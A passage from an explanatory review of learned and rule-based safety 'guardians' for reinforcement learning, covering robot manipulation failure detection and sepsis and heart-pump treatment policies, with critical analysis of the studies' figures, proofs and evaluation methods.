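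The researchers tested this in simulation on two long tasks, fetching a block from a drawer and sorting objects on a cluttered table, with about 100 runs per condition. Under normal conditions, every method succeeded every time. They then changed the lighting and textures, hid objects behind others and degraded the camera images. These are the averages under the changed conditions:

| Method | Success rate | Runs with a collision | Interventions per run |
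|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 57.5% | 71.7% | None |
| Calibrated guardian | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 |
| Uncalibrated guardian | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 |

The calibrated guardian helped the robot finish its tasks but prevented few collisions. Its success and collision rates add up to 144%, so at least 44% of runs succeeded despite a collision. The success rate alone would therefore make the guardian look much safer than it was.

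Calibration means adjusting the predicted probabilities so that they match how often the robot succeeds. Ghaleb and colleagues did this by dividing the logarithm of the predicted odds of success by a constant, T. With T = 2, for example, a predicted 90% chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 30 percentage points to 10.

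However, this kind of calibration never changes which of two situations is rated riskier, so any threshold on the calibrated estimate stops exactly the same actions as some threshold on the raw one. The uncalibrated guardian's better results must therefore come from how readily it intervened and from its fallback, which called the planner at once instead of pausing first. A calibrated guardian with a lower threshold might do as well, but the researchers examined other thresholds only by reanalysing recorded runs.

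More interventions also take more time. Planning a movement took between half a second and a second, and the researchers paused the simulation while the planner worked, whereas a real robot's surroundings would keep moving.

*Guardian: Detecting Robotic Manipulation Failures with Vision-Language Models* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks a robot's plan before it starts and compares images from before and after each step. The model is unrelated to the rule-based system of the same name. If it finds a mistake, the robot plans again or repeats the step, up to three times. This can stop a bad plan, but not a collision in the middle of a movement.

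The model needed many examples of failure, which are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. Pacaud and colleagues made them from recordings of successful attempts. In simulation, they altered the movements, for instance by leaving the gripper open. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a correct action, such as putting a cup on a plate, no longer matched it. They also replaced some final images with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. This gave them over 36,000 examples, about half of them failures.

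They then tested the model on three sets of real-world images it had not been trained on and compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

| Test set | Examples | Correct: trained model | Correct: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, completed steps | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| RoboFail, plans | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, completed steps | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 140 | 89% | 85% |
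| RoboVQA, completed steps | 357 | 85% | 79% |

The margins are small: on the RoboFail plans, the difference is one example out of 30. The researchers created the faulty plans in UR5-Fail with the same method they used for the training data, which probably made that test easier. Current general-purpose models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether specialised training would still give an advantage.

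Across four test sets, two of them built the same way as the training data, the model detected 76% of failed steps and raised false alarms on 9% of successful ones. It detected 96% of failures where nothing had happened, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or position. The model made most of its errors by misdescribing the images, and few by reasoning badly from a correct description.

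The model also helped a real robot arm with three new tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In half of the attempts, a person interfered by moving or swapping objects. Added up over the three tasks, the robot succeeded as follows:

| Checker | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
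| Trained model | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Some of the improvement comes from trying again, since even the untrained checker helped when a person interfered. When nobody interfered, the untrained checker made the robot perform worse because it could not reliably tell success from failure. The trained checker improved performance in both cases. With written reasoning, each check took 4.3 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A version that answered directly took 0.7 seconds and was slightly less accurate.

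### What the studies have in common

The guardians' reductions in failures are hard to compare because researchers measured failures differently. Shithil and Liu count a continuous violation as one event, however long it lasts. Yang and colleagues count falls, Ghaleb and colleagues count runs with at least one collision, and Pacaud and colleagues report only whether the robot finished its task. Converting the counts to hourly rates doesn't help much. SEVI had about 5 unsafe events per hour and the balancing robot dog had about 9 falls per hour of data, but SEVI's events, such as pressing too hard on a USB connector, are very different from falls.

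Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they show that greater safety sometimes reduces performance and sometimes doesn't. In the USB task, the safest method also had the highest success rate. In the simulated quadruped, a longer look-ahead reduced reward slightly, while tighter limits reduced it by more than half. With more interventions, the vision-language-action model became safer and more successful but needed nearly twice as many calls for help. A guardian's effect on performance seems to depend mostly on whether it stops the right actions and how good its fallback is.

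Headline results rarely include the failures that occurred while building the guardian. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps in advance, 649 of which involved a collision. The simulated tasks required between 363 and 3,466 such steps. Shithil and Liu needed 50 failed runs to set SEVI's thresholds, almost as many failures as the unguarded robot had in a session. SEVI prevented about 41 unsafe events per session, so it did not prevent more failures than those runs had caused until the second session. Building a guardian for a single short training run might therefore do more harm than the guardian prevents, unless designers can produce the necessary failures safely, as Pacaud and colleagues did.

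Few of the tests went beyond the training conditions. EGPO's test roads were new but came from the same generator as the training roads. Ghaleb and colleagues changed the conditions much more, though only in simulation, and they calibrated their guardian on milder versions of the same changes. Pacaud and colleagues used new tasks on a real robot, but their model checks the work only between movements. SEVI's critic missed more failing runs when Shithil and Liu changed the surroundings of the USB port. They measured this on separate test runs and did not let the robot learn under the new conditions, so the drop from 56 to 15 unsafe events applies only to the familiar setup.

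## Can a guardian for treatment advice learn from bad patient outcomes?

Robotics researchers can train a guardian on failures they provoke or simulate. Nobody can let a program try out doses on patients to see which doses are fatal, so a guardian for treatment advice has to learn from records of past care. In these records, the failure signal is usually a death that came days after the decisions that may have caused it. Doctors also chose each treatment for a reason, often how ill the patient looked, so patients who received different treatments differed beforehand.

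Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to raise the patient's blood pressure. If that isn't enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Patients who need vasopressors are in septic shock, and over 40% of them die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid also damages them, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

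### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, introduced the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learner that recommends doses of both treatments. It is an actor without a guardian, and it learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory values. The program sorts each block into one of 750 patient states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) explains. Five dose levels for each treatment give 25 possible actions. The program gained 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. It used the recorded transitions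 between states to work out which action in each state led to the highest expected score.

The researchers then compared the program's recommendations with what doctors had done in 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

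This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because agreement between the doctor and the program may partly be a sign that the patient is less ill. Someone with mild sepsis needs no vasopressor, so the doctor and the program are both likely to choose a dose of zero, and the patient is likely to survive anyway.

### Four hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined whether the AI Clinician's advice was safe. With help from clinical experts, they defined four hazards, each a likely overdose or underdose. They counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in the Boston records and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended them. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Doctors traditionally try to keep it above 65.

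| Hazard | Decisions where it could occur | Clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with blood pressure of 55 or less and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose, with normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

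In total, clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times, at 2.2% of all decision points. The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times, about 7% less often. Its rate was lower than the clinicians' rate for three of the hazards. For withholding fluid from patients with low blood volume, the difference was not statistically significant.

The clinicians' rates probably overstate their mistakes. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have less organ damage, so their doctors may have decided to wait. Doctors had probably stopped active treatment for others who were dying, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high deliberately, for example to maintain blood flow through narrowed arteries after a brain haemorrhage.

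Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' number but only 6% below the original program's. So many may have remained because the penalty was too small. If survival and death still counted for +100 and −100, 30 points would equal a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, and the program would still recommend a hazardous dose whenever it estimated a larger benefit from the records. Sorting patients into 750 states may also have contributed, since one state can contain patients on both sides of a blood pressure limit.

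The researchers estimated that the penalties reduced the value of the program's policy only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, and that the clinicians' policy had a value of 0. These estimates are hard to take literally. On the original scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that about one patient in 400 dies, and a value of 0 would mean that half die. In the AI Clinician's training data, 19% of patients had died within 90 days.

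The experts defined the hazards as limits on measured values, so a gate could instead check every recommendation against those limits and stop all four hazards from reaching a doctor. But it would also block deliberate exceptions, such as a high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. It would also need a rule for every other hazard, such as the sudden changes in vasopressor dose that Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tried to prevent by redesigning the model.

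### A gate made of clinical rules

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, put a rule-based gate in front of a policy that keeps learning during use. The policy chooses among five treatments for a simulated patient. Before treatment, the gate checks whether vital signs such as blood pressure, glucose and oxygen saturation are within fixed ranges. It also checks for contraindications, meaning conditions or other drugs that rule a treatment out. If oxygen saturation is critically low, the gate switches to a conservative treatment and requests expert input.

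The system also refers uncertain decisions to an expert. Five networks estimate the value of each treatment, and a decision counts as uncertain if their estimates for any treatment vary by more than about 20% of the average. This happened at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other learning methods.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about the gate. All five methods passed it at 99.9% of steps in the first evaluation, including one that earned less than half as much reward as the others. In the second evaluation, the researchers made new patients up to 22 years older partway through, and every method passed at 100% of steps. Under the simulator's settings, about a third of patients start with a glucose level outside the permitted range, so it is unclear how every step could pass. All the patients were synthetic, and Qin and colleagues list reliance on a simulator and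 on fixed clinical limits as weaknesses.

Written rules have an advantage in medicine because they don't depend on records of which patients survived. But a guardian based on such rules would allow a dose that looks reasonable when given and contributes to a death two days later.

### Learning from deaths

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, trained a guardian on patient deaths to identify *dead-ends*, states from which a patient will die whatever the doctors do, and the treatments that lead to them. Finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, which hospital records can't show. They argue that the same records may still be enough to recognise a bad treatment.

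They trained two networks. The first estimates a value Q_D, with a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else. The second estimates Q_R, with a reward of +1 for a recovery, meaning discharge from intensive care, and 0 for everything else. Neither uses discounting, so with perfect estimates the values would be true probabilities, unlike those of most safety critics. The first network learns from the equation

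Q_D(s, a) = E[r + max Q_D(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ the patient's next state and a′ the next treatment. The maximum means that the best possible treatment follows. The robots' safety critics instead assumed that the current policy would act next. If the estimates are exact, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s. It has three parts:

−Q_D(s, a) = F + P + M.

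F is the probability that the patient dies in the next step, P is the probability that the patient enters a dead-end, and M is the probability that neither happens but the patient later dies despite the best care. Suppose a dose kills 2% of patients within four hours and puts 18% in a dead-end. Of the remaining 80%, one in ten will die even with the best care, so M is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. Then −Q_D is 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.28.

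The guardian limits how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

The policy may therefore choose this dose at most 72% of the time. The cap works because M can't be negative, so −Q_D is at least F + P. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, −Q_D is at least 0.8, and the policy can choose that treatment at most 20% of the time.

This restriction is loose, because the policy could still choose the dose 72% of the time even if another dose had a risk of only 5%. In a dead-end, the cap is zero for all treatments, although the doctors still have to do something, if only to relieve pain.

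For their tests, Fatemi and colleagues used thresholds instead of the cap. A treatment gets a red flag if −Q_D is at least 0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75, and a yellow flag if it only meets the looser limits of 0.15 and 0.85. The second network filters out some of the first network's errors. It would be unnecessary if the estimates were perfect, because every patient in the data either dies or recovers, so −Q_D and Q_R would add up to one. The researchers flag a patient's state by applying the same limits to the median value of all 25 treatments.

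The researchers first tested the method in a small grid world with gates that end the game in "life" or "death". In some squares, the agent drifts towards a death gate whatever it does. The estimates identified most of these squares correctly. The researchers could check this only because they had designed the dead-ends themselves. In a hospital, nobody knows which patients were beyond saving, and a red flag at an estimated risk of 25% does not mean that death is certain.

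The hospital data came from 19,611 sepsis patients in Boston, of whom 1,881 died. A recurrent network condensed each patient's history of 44 measurements and past treatments into a state. The researchers set aside 20% of the patients for testing. The table shows how many of them had a red flag, either for the treatment they received or for their state:

| Hours before death or discharge | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived |
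|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

False alarms were rare. If all test patients had stayed for at least 24 hours, about 34 of the 282 who died and 16 of the 2,660 who survived would have had a treatment flag at that point. About two-thirds of the flags would have been for patients who later died. Misses were much more common. Four hours before death, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag for their state, and about 60% had no yellow flag either.

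Fatemi and colleagues also looked at what happened around the first flag in 151 patients, 74 of whom died. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, while doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply. The networks rated the treatments the patients received as clearly riskier than the five safest of the 25 options. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends.

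*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) made the guardian more cautious. This version estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and averages the worst fraction α of them. Its warnings came ten hours earlier on average, and detection increased by 20%.

Some of this gain may reflect a lower threshold. If the only outcomes are death and recovery, a risk of death p gives a worst-case average of p/α, capped at 1. With α = 0.1, a 3% risk counts as 30%. With perfect estimates, the new version would therefore give the same warnings as the old one with a lower threshold. Any further improvement has to come from how the new version handles uncertain estimates. It includes a penalty, much like the one in the conservative safety critic for robots, that raises the estimated risk of treatments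 doctors rarely used.

### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors raise the vasopressor dose when a patient gets worse, so high doses and deaths occur together in the records even if the drug helps. This problem is known as confounding by indication. A guardian trained on deaths may learn to classify high doses as dangerous when the illness caused the deaths.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 500 of them look worse at the bedside in ways nobody recorded, such as cold, mottled skin. A high dose reduces the risk of death by a fifth in both groups, from 50% to 40% in the sicker patients and from 10% to 8% in the others. The doctors give it to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others.

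| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 160 of 400 die | 50 of 100 die |
| Others | 8 of 100 die | 40 of 400 die |
| All | 168 of 500 die (34%) | 90 of 500 die (18%) |

The guardian can't distinguish the two groups, so it estimates a 34% risk of death for the high dose and 18% for the low dose, and gives only the high dose a red flag. The second network makes the same mistake because it learns from the same patients, and it estimates a 66% chance of recovery after the high dose. More records of this kind would make both networks more confident without correcting the mistake. If the guardian blocked the high dose and everyone received the low one, 300 patients would die instead of 258.

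Confounding can also make failing to treat patients look safe. In the hazard study, doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. These patients presumably survived more often than others, so a program trained on outcomes could learn that low blood pressure needs no treatment. A rule written by experts doesn't have this problem because it isn't learned from those outcomes.

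Fatemi and colleagues reply that, until shortly before the first flag, patients who later died had similar estimated values to those who survived, and similar scores on a standard scale of organ failure. They argue that this rules out the two groups being inherently different. But the patients in the example above also look identical in the records, which is why the guardian goes wrong. The rise in doses before the flag doesn't show that the doses did harm either, since doctors would also raise doses when a patient gets worse. Because measurements are averaged over four hours, it is often impossible to tell whether the higher dose or the decline came first.

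A better defence is that the networks use the patient's history rather than just a single snapshot, which leaves less room for hidden differences. The researchers warn against treating the flags as yes-or-no decisions, and say they have not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings. They leave the "causal entanglement" of treatments and outcomes to further work. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that recorded treatment decisions often depend on confounding information, such as a patient's lifestyle or insurance status, which can bias what a program learns. Assigning doses at random would break the link between illness and treatment, but doctors don't do that in ordinary care.

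The failure signal is also a problem, because a "death" in these data is the last entry for a patient who was about to die, and in some cases it marks when someone disconnected the life support. Fatemi and colleagues describe in detail three patients who died, and the notes for all three mention a wish, plan or request to stop life-prolonging treatment. A guardian trained on such cases may partly learn to recognise when families and doctors decide to stop treatment, which may not be when survival became impossible.

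### The doctor as the last gate

Since these systems only give advice, a doctor can still reject a dangerous dose. Jia and colleagues suggest that during a trial, doctors should choose a dose before they see the system's recommendation and make the final decision afterward. Researchers can then measure how the advice affects their decisions.

Researchers at Imperial College London, the home of the AI Clinician, ran such a test with 38 intensive care doctors (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each doctor assessed six simulated sepsis patients, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors also had to say whether they would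 stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. Doctors also asked for a second opinion in 36% of the cases with safe advice. By the same measure, they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations, depending on how often they did both.

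One in three recommendations in this experiment was unsafe. Suppose only one in 50 were unsafe, roughly the rate at which the retrained AI Clinician recommended one of the four hazards. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the same doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. These false alarms would do little direct harm, because the doctors would give the dose they had in mind, but patients would lose any benefit from the advice. Doctors might also become less alert if bad advice were this rare.

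Unsafe advice influenced prescriptions even though the doctors stopped most of it. On average, it shifted their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. A dose of 0.08 is the upper limit of the lowest of the AI Clinician's four non-zero dose levels. The most influenced doctors tended to ask for a second opinion. A researcher playing the nurse also tried to change each doctor's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. Two doctors, both junior, accepted a dose they had wanted to stop.

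Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The screen showed four explanations, including which measurements had mattered most and how the dose would change the predicted risk of death. The doctors did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often either. They apparently noticed that a dose was unusual without trying to find out why the program had recommended it.

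An extreme dose is relatively easy to notice, and Festor and colleagues caution that their results may overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in general. Before seeing any advice, the doctors in the eye-tracking study differed from the group's average by 217 millilitres of fluid an hour, so a moderately wrong recommendation could fall within the normal range. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that some sepsis treatments are associated with lower mortality than others, but that doctors may not know this when they have to decide. If a guardian had learned from confounded records that a helpful dose was dangerous, as in the example with 1,000 patients, its warning would look plausible, and many doctors would probably follow it.

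## Does keeping advice close to past practice make it safer?

Two recent clinical systems include a component their developers call a "guardian", which learns from past records which combinations of patient condition and treatment are common. Training then steers the policy away from rare combinations. Neither guardian uses data on which patients lived or died, and neither overrides decisions at the bedside. The reasoning is that a program can predict the effects of common treatments more reliably, and that doctors seldom do anything obviously lethal. Both systems score better than doctors in simulations, but there is no evidence yet that either would help a real patient.

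### A boundary around the records

Yan and colleagues built their system, OGSRL, for sepsis, using records of 18,923 intensive care stays in Boston. For each four-hour block, they describe the patient by 13 values, such as oxygen saturation, urine output and age, and the treatment by two, the doses of fluids and vasopressors. Each recorded decision is therefore a point in a 15-dimensional space.

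The guardian draws a boundary around these points. In Yan and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the boundary is a polynomial surface that encloses as little space as possible while leaving out no more than a small share of the points. Fitting this surface to more than about 50,000 decisions takes too much computing, so in the experiments they instead estimated how densely the recorded decisions lie around any given point. They set a density threshold so that a chosen share of the doctors' own decisions falls below it, and the guardian treats anything below the threshold as unfamiliar.

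Earlier methods checked only whether the treatment was familiar. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors rarely gave to patients in a given condition. Yan and colleagues point out in their conference slides that a familiar treatment can still lead to an unfamiliar condition. A litre of fluid may be an ordinary dose for a four-hour block, but a patient who receives one in every block for three days has had 18 litres, and the records may contain very few such patients. OGSRL therefore also limits how often the policy may bring patients into unfamiliar conditions.

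The policy trains on simulated patients. The simulator looks up the recorded cases that are most similar to the current condition and treatment, and uses what happened to them next. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24. Improving a patient's score from 2 to 1 therefore earns 0.5, but improving it from 12 to 11 earns less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from helping the sickest patients. While maximising this reward, it has to satisfy

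E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …] ≤ limit,

where g is 1 at a step with an unfamiliar combination of condition and treatment, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the left side is the average number of unfamiliar steps per patient. If that average is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of simulated patients can have an unfamiliar step at all. Discounting loosens this slightly. With γ = 0.99, an unfamiliar step in the tenth block after the start counts as only 0.90, so up to 5.5% of patients could have one there.

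OGSRL's separate safety limits come from medical guidelines. Oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour, because low output can be an early sign of kidney injury. Both limits apply to averages over simulated patients, so an individual patient can still fall below them.

### What the proof covers

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets these limits stays in the familiar region for a set number of steps and has real rewards and safety costs close to the simulated ones. The proof assumes that the density of recorded decisions varies smoothly and never drops below some minimum inside that region. They call the second assumption strong in general but reasonable here, and describe one step of the argument as heuristic. The guarantee also applies to the polynomial boundary, which they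 did not use in the experiments.

It is unclear how much data the boundary needs, because the theorem and its proof give different bounds. Let N be the number of recorded decisions and d the share of points that the fitted boundary may leave out minus the smaller share that the proof assumes. The theorem bounds the probability of a faulty boundary by exp(−2N²d), but the proof gives exp(−2Nd²), which is the standard result for averages of this kind. With d = 0.01, keeping that probability to 1% requires 16 decisions under the theorem's bound and about 23,000 under the proof's. The hospital records probably contain enough for either, but the proof assumes that all decisions are independent, which is not true of decisions about the same patient.

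The bound on the simulator's error needs far more data. One of its terms is

√[log(1/δ) / (N · h²⁸)],

where δ is a tolerated error probability and h is the distance within which the estimate treats two cases as similar. The exponent 28 comes from the 13 values before treatment, the 13 values after it and the two doses. Even with h = 0.5, N would have to be about 270 million for N · h²⁸ to reach 1. The theorem does show that the error shrinks with unlimited data, but it gives no useful limit for any real hospital's records.

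The proof also depends on the 13 values containing everything relevant about the patient. Yan and colleagues chose measurements that correlated with the SOFA score. Blood pressure is not one of them, although doctors give vasopressors mainly to raise it. Two patients with the same 13 values can therefore have very different blood pressures, which makes the simulator vulnerable to confounding by indication.

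### The estimated drop in mortality

OGSRL's main result is an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under standard care. Yan and colleagues got the 1.38% figure by letting the policy treat simulated patients and counting only those who reached a "dead" state during the run, which lasted up to 20 four-hour blocks.

| Policy | Guardian | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
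| Conservative Q-learning | No | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Yes | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Variant of conservative Q-learning | No | 82.7% | 4.81% |
| Variant of conservative Q-learning | Yes | 82.7% | 5.17% |
| OGSRL without the oxygen and urine limits | Yes | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| OGSRL | Yes | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Standard care | | | 6.32% |

Adding the guardian raised estimated mortality for both versions of conservative Q-learning. The increases are small and may be partly due to chance, but they contradict the paper's statement that policies with a guardian further reduced the estimates.

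The guardian made a much bigger difference to policies that trained in the simulator. Without it, two such policies agreed with doctors on only 0.004% of decisions. From one block to the next, they changed the fluid dose 76 and 258 times as much as doctors did. Their simulated patients behaved so erratically that Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality. This is good evidence that the guardian prevents absurd recommendations. With the guardian and the two medical limits, simulated patients also spent 50% less time with unsafe oxygen levels and 20% less time with unsafe urine output than under standard care.

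In the table, the policies that differ most from the doctors' decisions have the lowest estimated mortality. They are also the ones that trained in the same simulator that produced those estimates, so they could have learned its mistakes. Conservative Q-learning did not have this opportunity because it trained only on the records.

### Taking patients off a heart pump

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to supply the organs. Historically, 50% to 80% of patients died. A small pump inside the heart can take over part of its work. The pump has eight power levels, and doctors wean a recovering patient by lowering the level step by step before removing the pump. The manufacturer suggests going down two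 levels at a time and checking the patient after each reduction, but practice varies widely between care teams. Abiomed, which makes such pumps, helped fund the research and employed one of the researchers.

The data come from 379 patients, with an average of 65.5 hours each. The system, CORMPO, receives an hour of readings for 12 measurements, taken or derived from the pump's signals, and chooses a level for the next hour. It has no information about drugs or operations the patient received at the same time. The guardian estimates the density p of recorded data around a condition s and pump level a, and adjusts the reward r:

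adjusted reward = r − λ · [τ − log p(s, a)].

Combinations with a log density below the threshold τ lose reward, and those above it gain some. Tumay and colleagues set τ at the 35th percentile for the real data, so roughly a third of the doctors' own decisions probably count as unfamiliar.

They prefer density to the more common penalty for uncertain predictions because a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The records may contain few similar cases, or patients may respond differently to the same treatment however many cases there are. Penalising both makes a policy needlessly cautious in familiar but unpredictable situations. In a test with artificial data, adding noise lowered the reward of a method with an uncertainty penalty by 10.6% and left CORMPO's almost unchanged. However, Tumay and colleagues chose different settings for CORMPO on the noisy data, which may explain some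 of its stability.

On the real data, they set λ to 0.005. A combination with a density ten times below the threshold then loses only about 0.01 per step, while the reward for stable vital signs ranges from −2 to 2. Since each state contains 72 readings, densities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and very strange situations can still cost much more. But a λ this small undermines the paper's performance guarantee, which requires

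λ = γ · C · r_max/(1 − γ).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and C measures how quickly the model's predictions get worse as data become sparse. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 2, a λ of 0.005 corresponds to a C of about 0.000025. At that value, the guarantee is useful only if the model is almost as accurate in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones, in which case a guardian would add little.

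Tumay and colleagues tested the policies on a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts the patient's next hour from the last hour and the pump level. Each run lasted six simulated hours. The reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, the variation in pressure with each heartbeat. The measure of abrupt changes adds up jumps of more than two pump levels. The weaning score covers only hours in which the patient was stable, rising when the policy lowers the pump by one or two levels and falling when it raises the pump.

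| Policy | Reward | Abrupt changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 0.175 | 0.07 | 0.345 |
| Simulator training without a penalty | 0.420 | 0.46 | 0.147 |
| Simulator training with an uncertainty penalty | 0.373 | 0.98 | 0.042 |
| Lower values for unfamiliar actions | 0.530 | 0.60 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.02 | 0.173 |

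CORMPO earned 23% more reward than the doctors and almost never made abrupt changes, but plain imitation scored twice as high on weaning. Tumay and colleagues had designed an extra reward for weaning, but they set its weight to zero in the version for real patients. That left a penalty for sudden changes and a reward for good vital signs, which a policy can often earn by leaving the pump running. The result also depends on how the guardian measures density. When they used a neural network to measure it, the reward dropped to 0.516, below the doctors' score.

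The paper is inconsistent about whether the twin that scored the policy was also used to train it. The published algorithm trains the policy in the twin, but the appendix lists a separate group of seven models for training. Even if the training models were separate, the researchers scored different settings in the twin and kept the one with the best reward that also beat the other methods on the remaining measures. They then reported scores from the same twin, so those scores are not an independent test of the policy in either case.

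The twin also has weaknesses that matter for weaning. Its average prediction error was about 50% larger when the pump level changed than when it stayed the same. Tumay and colleagues mention that the model learned to copy heartbeats from its input. A simulator that partly repeats the last hour will underestimate how much a patient deteriorates after the pump level is reduced. When the researchers replayed the doctors' decisions in the twin, the rewards were mostly higher than in the actual records, by up to 60%. Scoring CORMPO and the doctors in the same twin cancels some of this bias, but only if the bias is equally large for both.

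### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Both research teams had to estimate how a new policy would perform using data from treatments that doctors had chosen by their own judgement. This is called off-policy evaluation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls the doctors' way of choosing treatments the behavioural policy and the new one the target policy.

One approach is importance sampling, the same weighting by probability ratios that can correct an actor's training next to a recovery policy. Here each patient's real outcome gets a weight:

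ρ = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doctors(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_doctors(a₂|s₂)] × …

Suppose doctors give a certain dose to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would give it to 80%. Each patient who received that dose counts four times. If the new policy would never give the dose, those patients don't count. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates how patients would do under the new policy.

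Because the factors multiply, most patients drop out. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one sepsis policy, a group of 3,855 patients provided only as much evidence as a few dozen. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If a policy recommends one specific dose each time and doctors agree with it 80% of the time, they agree on all 18 blocks of a three-day record for about 1.8% of patients, or 70 out of 3,855. At OGSRL's agreement rate of 54.9%, less than one of 18,923 patients would remain. In practice, agreement is probably concentrated in easy cases, so more patients would remain, but they would not be representative of sepsis patients.

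The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and test the new policy on simulated patients. Tumay and colleagues chose this because their records contain too few cases of some situations for importance sampling, and because doctors can inspect simulated patients. But a simulator is also inaccurate where cases are scarce, and it can still produce a precise-looking number there, whereas importance sampling would at least give a very wide margin of error.

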